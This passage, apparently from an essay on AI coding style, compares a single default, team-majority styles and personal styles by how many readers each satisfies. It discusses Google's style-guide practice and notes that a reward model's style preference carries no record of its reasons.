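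| Style the model writes | Mixed teams: author | Mixed teams: teammates | Like-minded teams: author | Like-minded teams: teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default for everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each team's majority style | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Each author's own style | 100% | 52% | 100% | 82% |

In mixed teams, personal styles satisfy more people than a single default only if fewer than five teammates read each piece of code. In like-minded teams, the team's style satisfies more people than personal styles once two teammates read each piece. In the ratings of Java classes, serious dissent was less common within one company than overall, which is thin evidence that real teams are at least somewhat like-minded.

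The main argument for a single default, which the table leaves out, is that people benefit from consistency even when they would have chosen another style. Schwartz argues that engineers read uniform code faster, move between projects more easily, and can build tools that work everywhere. This argument rests on Google's experience rather than an experiment, and Google limits how far it applies. When conventions conflict, a file's own conventions take precedence over the team's, and the team's over those of the whole codebase.

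Any Google engineer can also propose a change to a style guide by pointing to a problem in existing code. Most entries in the guides record the arguments on both sides, so that the arbiters can reconsider a rule when circumstances change. A reward model's preference for one style over another comes with no such record. A developer who dislikes the preference can write an instruction for one project, but can't find out why the model has it or whom to ask to change it.
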